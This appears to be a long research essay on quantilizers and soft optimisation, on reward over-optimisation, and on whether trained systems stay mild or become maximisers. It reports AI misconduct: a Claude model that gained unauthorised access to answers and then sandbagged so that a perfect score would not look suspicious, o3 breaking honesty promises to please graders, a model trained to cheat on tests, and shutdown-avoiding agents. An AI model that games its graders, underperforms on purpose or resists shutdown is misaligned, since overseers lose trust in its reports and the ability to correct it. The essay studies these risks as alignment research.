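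In theory, the quantilizer should have done best in Video Pinball. It is the only task with a ceiling on the unstated reward, because trapping the ball can lose points but never gain them, so it is the only one where the quantilizer has a useful guarantee. Yet lowering q did not even clearly raise the score there, which suggests that the trained networks approximated quantilizers poorly. Scarce data may be part of the reason, since q = 0.01 leaves only 4 games of pinball, compared with 9 demonstrations from Mountain Car and about 38 from Hopper.

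Carey names two sources of error that could void the guarantee. The quantilizer has only a sample from the base distribution, and the network only approximates Q. The Hopper agent adds a third, because it applied the average of the movements that its networks predicted for each joint instead of drawing a movement at random. If demonstrators pushed a joint forwards half the time and backwards half the time, such an agent would not push it at all, even though the demonstrators always pushed it. The experiments are decent evidence that imitating good demonstrations avoids the crude exploits that a maximiser finds, but they do not test the 1/q bound, because nobody measured how much more likely the agents made any particular behaviour.

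### Over-optimisation when the sampling is exact

Language models allow cleaner experiments, because a program can draw thousands of answers from exactly the distribution it is supposed to use. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the standard design in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised a language model's answers against the proxies. As the answers moved further from the original model's, the gold score rose and then fell, roughly along a quadratic curve. It fell more slowly with larger proxies and more training data.

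When best-of-n produces such a fall, the cause is the score and how hard the program selects for it. The program samples the base model exactly, so neither the base distribution nor the planner is at fault.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* isolates this effect with 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The proxy agreed with the true reward on ordinary answers, but among the top-scoring answers, a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. The paper tests soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). It picks at random when λ = 0 and approaches best-of-n as λ grows, but at any λ, no answer can become more than n times as likely as in a single draw. With a well-chosen λ, it achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards, even when the proxy and true reward disagreed only on the top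 5% of answers.

A second experiment used small proxy models, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. The researchers scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger, a well-chosen setting reached the peak. No selection worked best for proxies that conflicted with the gold model from the start.

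The paper also introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and keeps the best. With 100 draws on average, its cap is 100 and its average rank is 0.990, the same as for best-of-100. Its distribution is almost identical to the target of KL-penalised training on ranks. At equal average rank, their KL divergences from the base model differ by less than 0.01 nats. Engineers who can run enough draws can therefore get nearly the same distribution with a short hand-written loop, without the errors of a trained planner.

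*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* works out how much harm a scoring error must do. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base model's answers. A standard inequality then limits the average error on the answers that a quantilizer selects:

E_Q[|error|] ≤ ε/√q.

With q = 0.01, selection can multiply the error by ten. This is less than the factor of 100 in Taylor's bound because a root-mean-square error already gives extra weight to rare large mistakes. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid a loss of this order relative to a policy that strays equally far from the base model. Best-of-n comes close to that limit if n is well chosen and the ideal policy makes no answer vastly more likely than the base model does. In less favourable cases, its loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3) instead of ε, where ε is the error. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001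 would then produce a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.001, however many answers the program drew.

### Simple behaviour that no person would choose

The most direct argument against trusting a learned base distribution comes from *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). It begins with the fact that, measured by KL divergence, a system can stay very close to an imitator that models people very well and still be infinitely far from people. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator and the system each take it once in 1,000 times. The divergence between system and imitator is zero, and the imitator's training loss is about 0.001 nats. But the divergence of the system from people is infinite, because it does something they never do.

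Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. It gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and updates on what people do. For any simple event that has never happened, each hypothesis has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then switches to searching for plans with a high score. The counterpart's program is longer by Δ bits, enough to describe the event, the score, a target value and a search procedure, so its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. Observations made before the event cannot change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. Once the event happens, the imitator must therefore give the score-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), even if no person would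 behave that way.

An agent under a KL constraint can wait for a simple event that the demonstrations don't contain, incur the Δ bits of divergence once, and then pursue its score almost freely. More demonstrations help only by covering more of the simple events, so that the next new one takes a longer description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

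The same reasoning applies to quantilizers. The proof limits the ratio of the score-seeking policy's probability to the imitator's for every course of action, not just on average, so a strict cap doesn't block that policy once 1/q reaches 2^Δ. The failure therefore comes from the learned base, whatever the decision rule. How soon it matters depends on Δ, which includes the code for a search procedure. If Δ is 200 bits, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises the probability of the switch from 2^(−200) to about 2^(−193), which is still negligible. The theorem is a serious problem for strong optimisation and for agents that run long enough to accumulate many bits, but a much smaller one for a single mild selection.

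Other unwanted behaviour can require far less KL divergence from the base model. Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an open-weight language model that was close to the state of the art when they wrote. The agent played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and Mixtral played the student. A sentiment model rewarded the agent for the student's cheerful replies. The agent's network had a built-in limit of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) on its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation.

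With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent also changed from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used much of its 20 nats in the first few turns, after which continued silence used almost none. The agents with 10 nats did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time.

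When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent in the 10-nat case and more frequent in the 20-nat case. A small average penalty per token can therefore be misleading, because one switch with a large penalty can change everything that follows.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the system's silence to the imitator. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that occurs about once in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers repeatedly answer a student with silence even that often. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't count such conversations in the training data. They also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experiment supports only part of the theorem's reasoning. It does show that a system can stay within a fairly tight limit and still behave in a way its designers would never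 have approved.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of hypotheses that remain plausible enough given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. As long as the set contains the true hypothesis, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do, so γ(a)/τ(a) is at most 1. Any limit relative to the imitator is then also a limit relative to people, and a quantilizer would recover Taylor's bound with the human value of k.

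The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an infinite lifetime, so requests eventually become rare. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for realistic problems. Several separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, though, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the models cover all the plausible hypotheses.

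### What a KL penalty allows a trained planner to do

Even with a perfect base distribution, a planner trained under a KL penalty may have no useful cap on the probability it gives a plan. This can be a serious problem when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, while their true utility is no higher than the base model's.

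For example, suppose the chance that a base plan scores above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The average score is 1.5. A planner can raise the average by 15 points in either of these ways, or in many others.

| Plans that the planner favours | Chance under the base | Chance under the planner | KL divergence | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.2 bits | 10 million times |
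| Scores above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 bits | 10 trillion times |

The second planner looks about 500 times safer by KL divergence and is a million times worse by the measure that determines Taylor's bound.

Kwa and colleagues think training is likely to find such policies, though they don't claim it must, if it holds the KL divergence at a fixed level and the error is heavy-tailed. A planner could then raise its proxy score by improving its ordinary answers, by exploiting the error more often or by exploiting it more severely. The last of these would raise the score most for the least divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, true utility can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

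They also analyse a rule that accepts only plans with a proxy score above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, if the error is independent of true utility and has the heavier tail, the average true utility of the accepted plans falls back to the base average as the threshold rises, because the highest-scoring plans are then the ones with the largest errors. This would happen even with a perfect base distribution and planner, so it is another reason to stop at a moderate q. Light tails don't guarantee success either. In one of their examples, the error is bell-shaped and zero on average, but only mediocre plans have any error, and strict selection picks only those plans.

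Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and 16,000 answers from a chat model with the larger one. The score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for sequences with extreme rewards. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it just 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence for a reward gain of about 0.02. These reward models therefore don't seem to allow the large gains at small divergence that the theorem describes. Since over-optimisation still occurs with light-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues suspect that it usually happens because error and utility are linked, so that answers the reward model overrates also tend to be bad.

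### Penalties that limit rare plans

A stricter penalty can restore a cap without requiring the exact quantilizer formula. The chi-squared divergence, in the form that *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses, is

½ × (E_π[π(a)/γ(a)] − 1).

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so a few very large ratios dominate it. For the first planner in the table above, the KL divergence is 0.2 bits and the chi-squared divergence is about 50,000.

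Under the chi-squared penalty, the best policy multiplies a plan's base probability by (U(a) − λ)/β if its score U(a) exceeds a threshold λ, and by zero otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Above the threshold, the multiplier grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared policy can make a plan at most 11 times as likely, while the KL policy can make one up to about 22,000 times as likely. When plans are scored by rank and none can become more than 100 times as likely, the chi-squared policy reaches an average rank of 0.993, compared with 0.990 for best-of-100 and 0.995 for the quantilizer.

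The paper turns this into a hand-written algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws a batch of answers to estimate λ, then accepts or rejects further answers at random so that the accepted one has nearly the right distribution. Extra draws make the approximation more accurate without making the selection stronger, whereas in best-of-n the number of draws sets both the accuracy and the strength of selection.

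In the main comparison, a small language model, Phi-3 Mini, answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), and mathematics and chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU). Each method could use up to 8,192 draws. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, first for best-of-n and then for the chi-squared method.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
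|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

The new method helps most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, and many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers chose the best β for it but not the best n for best-of-n. Still, the new method avoided the steady decline that best-of-n showed with the weak reward model, without training a planner.

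In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) apply the chi-squared penalty during training instead. They call a score a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and they define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy. They prove that the proxy score minus a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. The penalty has to be larger when the correlation is weaker.

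A short calculation shows how demanding this kind of guarantee is for a quantilizer. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages, and let r be their correlation. The average true reward of the selected plans is then at least

r × (average proxy score) − √((1 − r²)(1/q − 1)).

If proxy scores follow a bell curve, this bound guarantees an improvement over the base policy only when r exceeds 0.78 at q = 0.5, 0.86 at q = 0.1, and 0.97 at q = 0.01. Actual results will often be better, because the bound assumes the worst case for the part of the true reward that the proxy misses.

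Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty so that it compares occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Language-model training usually compares the probabilities of individual actions, but small changes in action can lead to very different situations. A driver who always steers slightly too far left differs little from a normal driver in each action, and soon leaves the road. Kosoy's quantilal policy uses a quantity very close to the occupancy measure, but it limits the largest ratio instead of an average.

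They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model. In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars had to keep traffic flowing. The proxy was average speed and the true aim was a short total commute. In ordinary driving, higher average speed went with a shorter total commute, but this stopped being true once training optimised speed alone. In all four settings, penalising changes in occupancy led to a higher true reward than penalising changes in action. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive than the KL version to the strength of the penalty, and often did better.

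This is the most encouraging evidence for trained planners, because it covers several fairly realistic tasks. But the occupancy penalty relies on another network, trained to distinguish the planner's behaviour from the base policy's, and that network could be wrong about rare situations in the same way as an imitator. Some ratios could also be large even when the average penalty is low.

Total variation distance is not an improvement on the KL divergence. It measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes, so a limit of 1% would let an agent move 1% of its probability onto the highest-scoring plan, even one that people never choose. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are best for the flawed score. This would be true even with a perfect model of people.

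### Stopping the optimisation early

Another safeguard leaves the training objective unchanged and stops training before the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* first measures how often this fall happens. The researchers generated small grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, paired true rewards with proxies of varying quality, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell.

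Optimising a proxy can raise the true reward at first and then lower it, for a geometric reason. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function increases fastest in one direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face. The proxy still rises along the new path, though more slowly, while the true reward may begin to fall.

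The stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops once the gain has slowed to half that rate. The paper proves that before this point, no true reward within the permitted angle can have fallen. In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It often stops training while the actual true reward is still rising, because it guards against a fall in every possible true reward within the angle.

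Like the cut-off in a quantilizer, this rule limits optimisation according to how much designers trust the score, and it would also apply to a hand-written planner. If the real angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The angle gives every state equal weight, even those rarely visited. A reward model that is excellent on ordinary behaviour but wrong in unseen situations could therefore be at a large angle from the true reward, and tests on ordinary behaviour would not reveal it.

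## Whether a soft optimiser stays soft

Taylor's bound limits how likely a quantilizer is to choose any particular plan, including building a harder optimiser to do its work or rewriting its own code to become one. A reflectively stable agent would do neither. People who write the decision rule by hand have to ask whether it permits either plan. Those who train the whole system must also ask whether it was ever a soft optimiser, or only behaved like one because training rewarded that.

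### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a target. With a target of nine paperclips, for example, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser takes the best option at every decision and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E[U | a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists].

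If a satisficer has a strategy for reaching its target, it can also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser find a strategy. This is easier when the original strategy is complicated and self-modification is simple. Armstrong sets aside the special case in which other agents punish maximisers.

The inequality shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, which is weaker than wanting to. Several readers objected that an agent already sure of its target has no reason to change, but another described a case where a satisficer does have one. Sally, who needs an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. She gets eight if she loses, and if she wins she can take nine or turn them down for ten. As a satisficer she would be unable to refuse the nine, so she expects 8.5. If she became a maximiser, she would hold out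 for ten and expect 9, which meets her target.

An agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance doesn't need the rewrite, because it can plan to refuse the nine. But in this game, a maximiser would make the same plan. Armstrong concluded that such agents would often act like maximisers anyway.

One critic thought that the problem came from leaving satisfaction out of the utility function. If utility is 1 when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise, an agent would rather stay as it is than become something that makes paperclips without limit. SatisfIA's aspirations have a similar upper limit. Armstrong answered that the critic's agent already maximises a bounded function. Bounding the utility of outcomes also doesn't guarantee mild behaviour. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, an AI that gets full utility for painting at least one car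 pink still prefers a 99.99% chance of success to a 99.9% chance, and there may always be another precaution that uses more energy.

Yudkowsky argues that satisficing allows an agent to remain a satisficer but also to adopt other ways of thinking. A satisficer would readily build another satisficer, and it may build a maximiser just as readily, without altering its own code. A reader of Armstrong's post thought the more realistic danger was that a satisficer would build a maximising helper to gather resources, and that the helper would carry on unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its goal.

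### What fixed algorithms can rule out

Yudkowsky allows an exception for an agent that runs every step locally on a fixed, known algorithm that definitely doesn't maximise. The agent must also never build a computation in its environment, or a conditional step in its plans, that is more complicated than a pocket calculator.

A hand-written quantilizer for a board game can meet these conditions. It outputs only moves, and no sequence of moves contains a program. Engineers can confirm this by reading the code, which is the advantage SatisfIA sees in hard-coding the decision rule. A trained network that plays the same game doesn't qualify, because nobody knows which algorithm it runs.

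The exception gets harder to meet as agents become more useful. An agent that writes software routinely produces computations, and one that runs a laboratory sends out long conditional instructions. The agent's selection loop may stay unchanged, but it governs only how the agent picks a plan, not the processes the plan starts. Designers could keep the assurance by forbidding plans that contain programs, contracts or requests to other AI systems, but this would rule out most of the tasks people want a powerful agent to do.

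Gillen's planner stops qualifying for the exception early for another reason, because it relies on a learned model to propose its steps. Even SatisfIA's planner on a small grid doesn't strictly qualify, because it has to work out what a maximiser would do. So hand design has an advantage in reflective stability, but mainly for agents too limited to build anything dangerous.

### The successors a quantilizer might build

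A quantilizer is not indifferent between all acceptable plans, and Yudkowsky considers this its key improvement on satisficing. If plans from the base distribution create a maximiser with probability b, a quantilizer creates one with probability at most b/q. The table gives this upper limit for three cut-offs.

| Share of base plans that create a maximiser | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
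| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | no limit |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 | no limit | no limit |

The true chance of choosing a plan that hands the task to a maximiser may be close to the limit. By Armstrong's inequality, handing over the task tends to raise the expected score, so many of these plans will be in the top fraction.

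Whether a quantilizer stays soft therefore depends on whose behaviour its base distribution describes. Records of office work from 1990 contain no plans that launch a capable AI agent, but a model of engineers who delegate most of their work to such agents would often generate them. A quantilizer with a small q might then select almost nothing else.

Many maximisers are harmless, such as a route planner that finds the shortest path. Designers can use Taylor's theorem without separating these from the dangerous kind. If the hidden cost of a plan includes everything that its successors go on to do, the average hidden cost k already covers the risk. But to measure k, designers would have to follow the successors' effects, perhaps for years, because a short test of the original plan would miss them.

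Gillen's 2023 post acknowledges that quantilizers aren't always reflectively stable. A commenter replied that they can be, and that the researcher Alex Appel had work on this that should soon be public. The comment gives no theorem or conditions, so it doesn't establish that quantilizers are stable in general. The two statements are compatible. If no plan in the base distribution leads to a maximiser, the quantilizer will never create one. If some plans do, it may sometimes create one, because the proxy utility will usually rank a maximising successor above a soft one. Only the rarity of such plans limits how often this happens.

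The base distribution matters more when quantilizers repeatedly choose their successors. In Abram Demski's idea of recursive quantilization, a quantilizer selects an improved version of itself, which then selects the next version, and so on. This is meant to let the system learn better standards for judging answers, as well as better answers. Suppose 1% of the designs in the base distribution are maximisers, these score highest, and q is 0.1. The first quantilizer then picks a maximiser 10% of the time.

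The chance of reaching a maximiser depends on which base distribution later generations use. If each generation returns to the original one, and maximisers never choose soft successors, that chance is 19% after two generations and 65% after ten. If each generation instead starts from the distribution that the previous one selected, 10% of the second generation's designs are maximisers, and they make up its entire top tenth.

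The risk is tolerable if the base distribution is fixed and maximisers are far rarer in it. If they make up one in a million of the base distribution at every stage, a hundred generations at q = 0.1 carry a total risk of at most 0.1%. A recursive scheme that revises its own base distribution loses this assurance unless people check each revision against something outside the system.

### Gains in power

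Gillen's best guess at a remedy was to penalise plans that gain much more power than anyone would expect of a quantilizer, using Alex Turner's method of attainable utility preservation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes the method. The agent is rewarded for its task and penalised for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals, which can be random. Agents with this penalty behaved more conservatively in small grid worlds and in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live and die by simple rules.

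Creating a powerful assistant would greatly change what an agent could achieve, so the penalty should discourage it. But a successor that takes no orders might have enormous effects while leaving its creator's abilities almost unchanged. The penalty is also one more measure that the designers may have specified badly. Turner doesn't present it as a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

The thesis also contains a result that counts against quantilizers with the wrong base distribution. Turner first proves that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid shutdown. He then extends the result to "parametrically retargetable" decision procedures, which include quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. Designers can redirect the choices of such procedures by changing a parameter such as the goal.

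A small example shows why softness doesn't make an agent more likely to accept shutdown. An agent faces 100 possible outcomes, of which one follows from accepting shutdown and 99 require it to keep running. Each outcome gets a different score from 1 to 100 at random. A maximiser accepts shutdown only if that outcome scores 100, which has a 1% chance. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the ten highest-scoring outcomes. The shutdown outcome has a 10% chance of being in the top ten and then a 10% chance of being picked, so the quantilizer also has a 1% chance of accepting shutdown. So does an agent that ignores its goal and picks at random from all 100 outcomes. If 999 outcomes require the agent to keep running instead of 99, all three chances fall to 0.1%.

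This tendency comes from counting outcomes equally, which a human base distribution doesn't do. If people accept shutdown 99.9% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 refuses it at most 1% of the time, however many outcomes refusal would make possible. At q = 0.001 the bound rises to 100% and no longer limits refusals. The theorem also concerns most possible goals, and designers don't choose goals at random. The theorem is a further argument against uniform base distributions rather than against quantilizing itself.

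Turner adds that useful training processes are often retargetable too. The same process can produce systems with many different aims, depending on the rewards, the data and how learning happens to go. This matters most when a system acquires an aim its designers did not intend.

### Soft behaviour for other reasons

Training can reward soft choices without producing a system that chooses softly. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos model reports that the model once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. Its reasoning was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who saw only the score could mistake this for soft optimisation.

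*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports this incident as part of a study of systems that do the right thing for the wrong reason. An early example of such a system is a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right through a level, when its designers wanted it to collect a coin. The coin had been on the right during training, so both aims led to the same behaviour.

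The aim that concerns them most is reward-seeking. A reward-seeker models its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It may want reward for its own sake or only as a means, for example to avoid modification until it can pursue something else. Gillen's warning about trained planners that only pretend to optimise weakly concerns the second kind.

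Kolb's training reward has a cap and a penalty for straying from the base distribution. A system that cares only about this reward would be very good at selecting plans softly, and its outputs during training could be identical to those of a system that is soft by disposition. But it would be soft only because of the cap and the penalty, so if it came to believe that neither still applied, it would have no reason to keep selecting plans softly.

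Further training of the same sort might not help. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker which correctly predicts its grader receives high reward, so training has nothing to correct. If designers penalise it for optimising too hard in one setting, it may learn only that the grader checks for hard optimisation there.

### Measuring whether models follow their graders

To detect such an aim, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. They fine-tune two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

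The documents need to contrast the two authorities' preferences. In preliminary experiments they described only one authority's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it, so a model that served users faithfully could look like a reward-seeker. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models may recognise that as a test. They checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

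They then applied it to intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
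| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The effect of o3's beliefs about its grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. Over the run, o3 increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership and an invented EU law, while its preferences among those three changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

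These results make the concern about learned soft optimisers concrete, because if honesty can depend this strongly on what a model predicts its grader will reward, restraint could too. But the study measures whose preferences a model follows, not how hard it pursues them. A model could follow its grader's preferences closely and still stop at a good score. None of the models were trained to be soft, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

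In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on another model, Olmo 3, whose developers openly published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The effect didn't appear. This type of training therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but one negative result on one model doesn't show which differences between the two runs mattered.

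The method could test softness more directly. Researchers could tell one copy of a trained quantilizer that graders reward the highest possible score, and tell another that graders reward stopping at a good score. If both copies kept choosing from the top 1% of the base distribution, their softness would not depend on what they believe graders reward.

### Which traits spread during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for calculating why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning, by separating and measuring the training pressures that act on it. The researchers verified the framework on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

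An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL* (2026), helps explain the prediction. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Let p be the share that does, and let R₁ and R₀ be the average rewards with and without that reasoning. In its simplest form, this kind of selection follows

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀).

If both kinds of attempt earn the same reward, p does not change. If attempts that reason about reward earn more, they spread, slowly at first and then quickly. In the toy model, both approaches also improve with practice, so reward-seeking can take over even if it earns less at first, provided it improves fast enough.

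Variety matters because what a model learns in one environment carries over to others. Suppose that reasoning about reward carries over at a tenth strength and task-specific habits at a hundredth. With 100 environments, the model then learns to reason about reward about 11 times as fast as in a single environment, but learns task-specific habits only twice as fast. In the toy model, reward-seeking needs more environments to dominate if it is rarer at the start. The post lists several of the toy model's unrealistic assumptions, including that skill at a task doesn't help a reward-seeker do the same task.

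According to the equation, a capped reward should weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking on easy tasks, because ordinary habits already get nearly the maximum reward. The pressure remains on tasks where ordinary habits fall short of the threshold, which are the tasks for which developers most want a learned planner.

Varied training could also strengthen softness, because a disposition to stop at a good plan might carry over between tasks. Neither the framework nor the toy model shows whether this disposition or the opposite one would spread faster under a soft objective. That would depend on how common each was in the original model and how well each carried over, and researchers could measure both.

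Reward is only one of the aims that training might instil. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations that fit training about equally well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting may help, since it narrows the gap between what the designers intend and what training rewards. A designer of soft optimisers would have to consider the whole family, because a test for reward-seeking could miss a planner that is soft for some other strategic reason.

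### Whether anyone can inspect a learned planner

Reading a model's written reasoning is the easiest way to inspect it, but it is incomplete. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in sampled training episodes and, in about 5% of them, found signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

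In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, without being given a planning algorithm. They used simple classifiers to read its internal activity and found that it represented where it would move and which way it would push each box. When they altered these representations, its moves changed to match. The network seemed to form its plans by searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

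Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network the same year. Certain channels in its memory store future moves in particular directions, and the connections between channels extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, allowing an alternative route to develop.

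So training can produce a planner that people can partly read. But Sokoban has a simple goal that the researchers knew beforehand, and the network is tiny compared with a language model. They were also looking for the plan the network would follow. To confirm a quantilizer's cap, they would have to find out how a network chooses among several good plans and show that it never makes a rare one much more likely than the base distribution does. They would also have to check whether the same mechanism operates when the network's inputs suggest that nobody is grading it.
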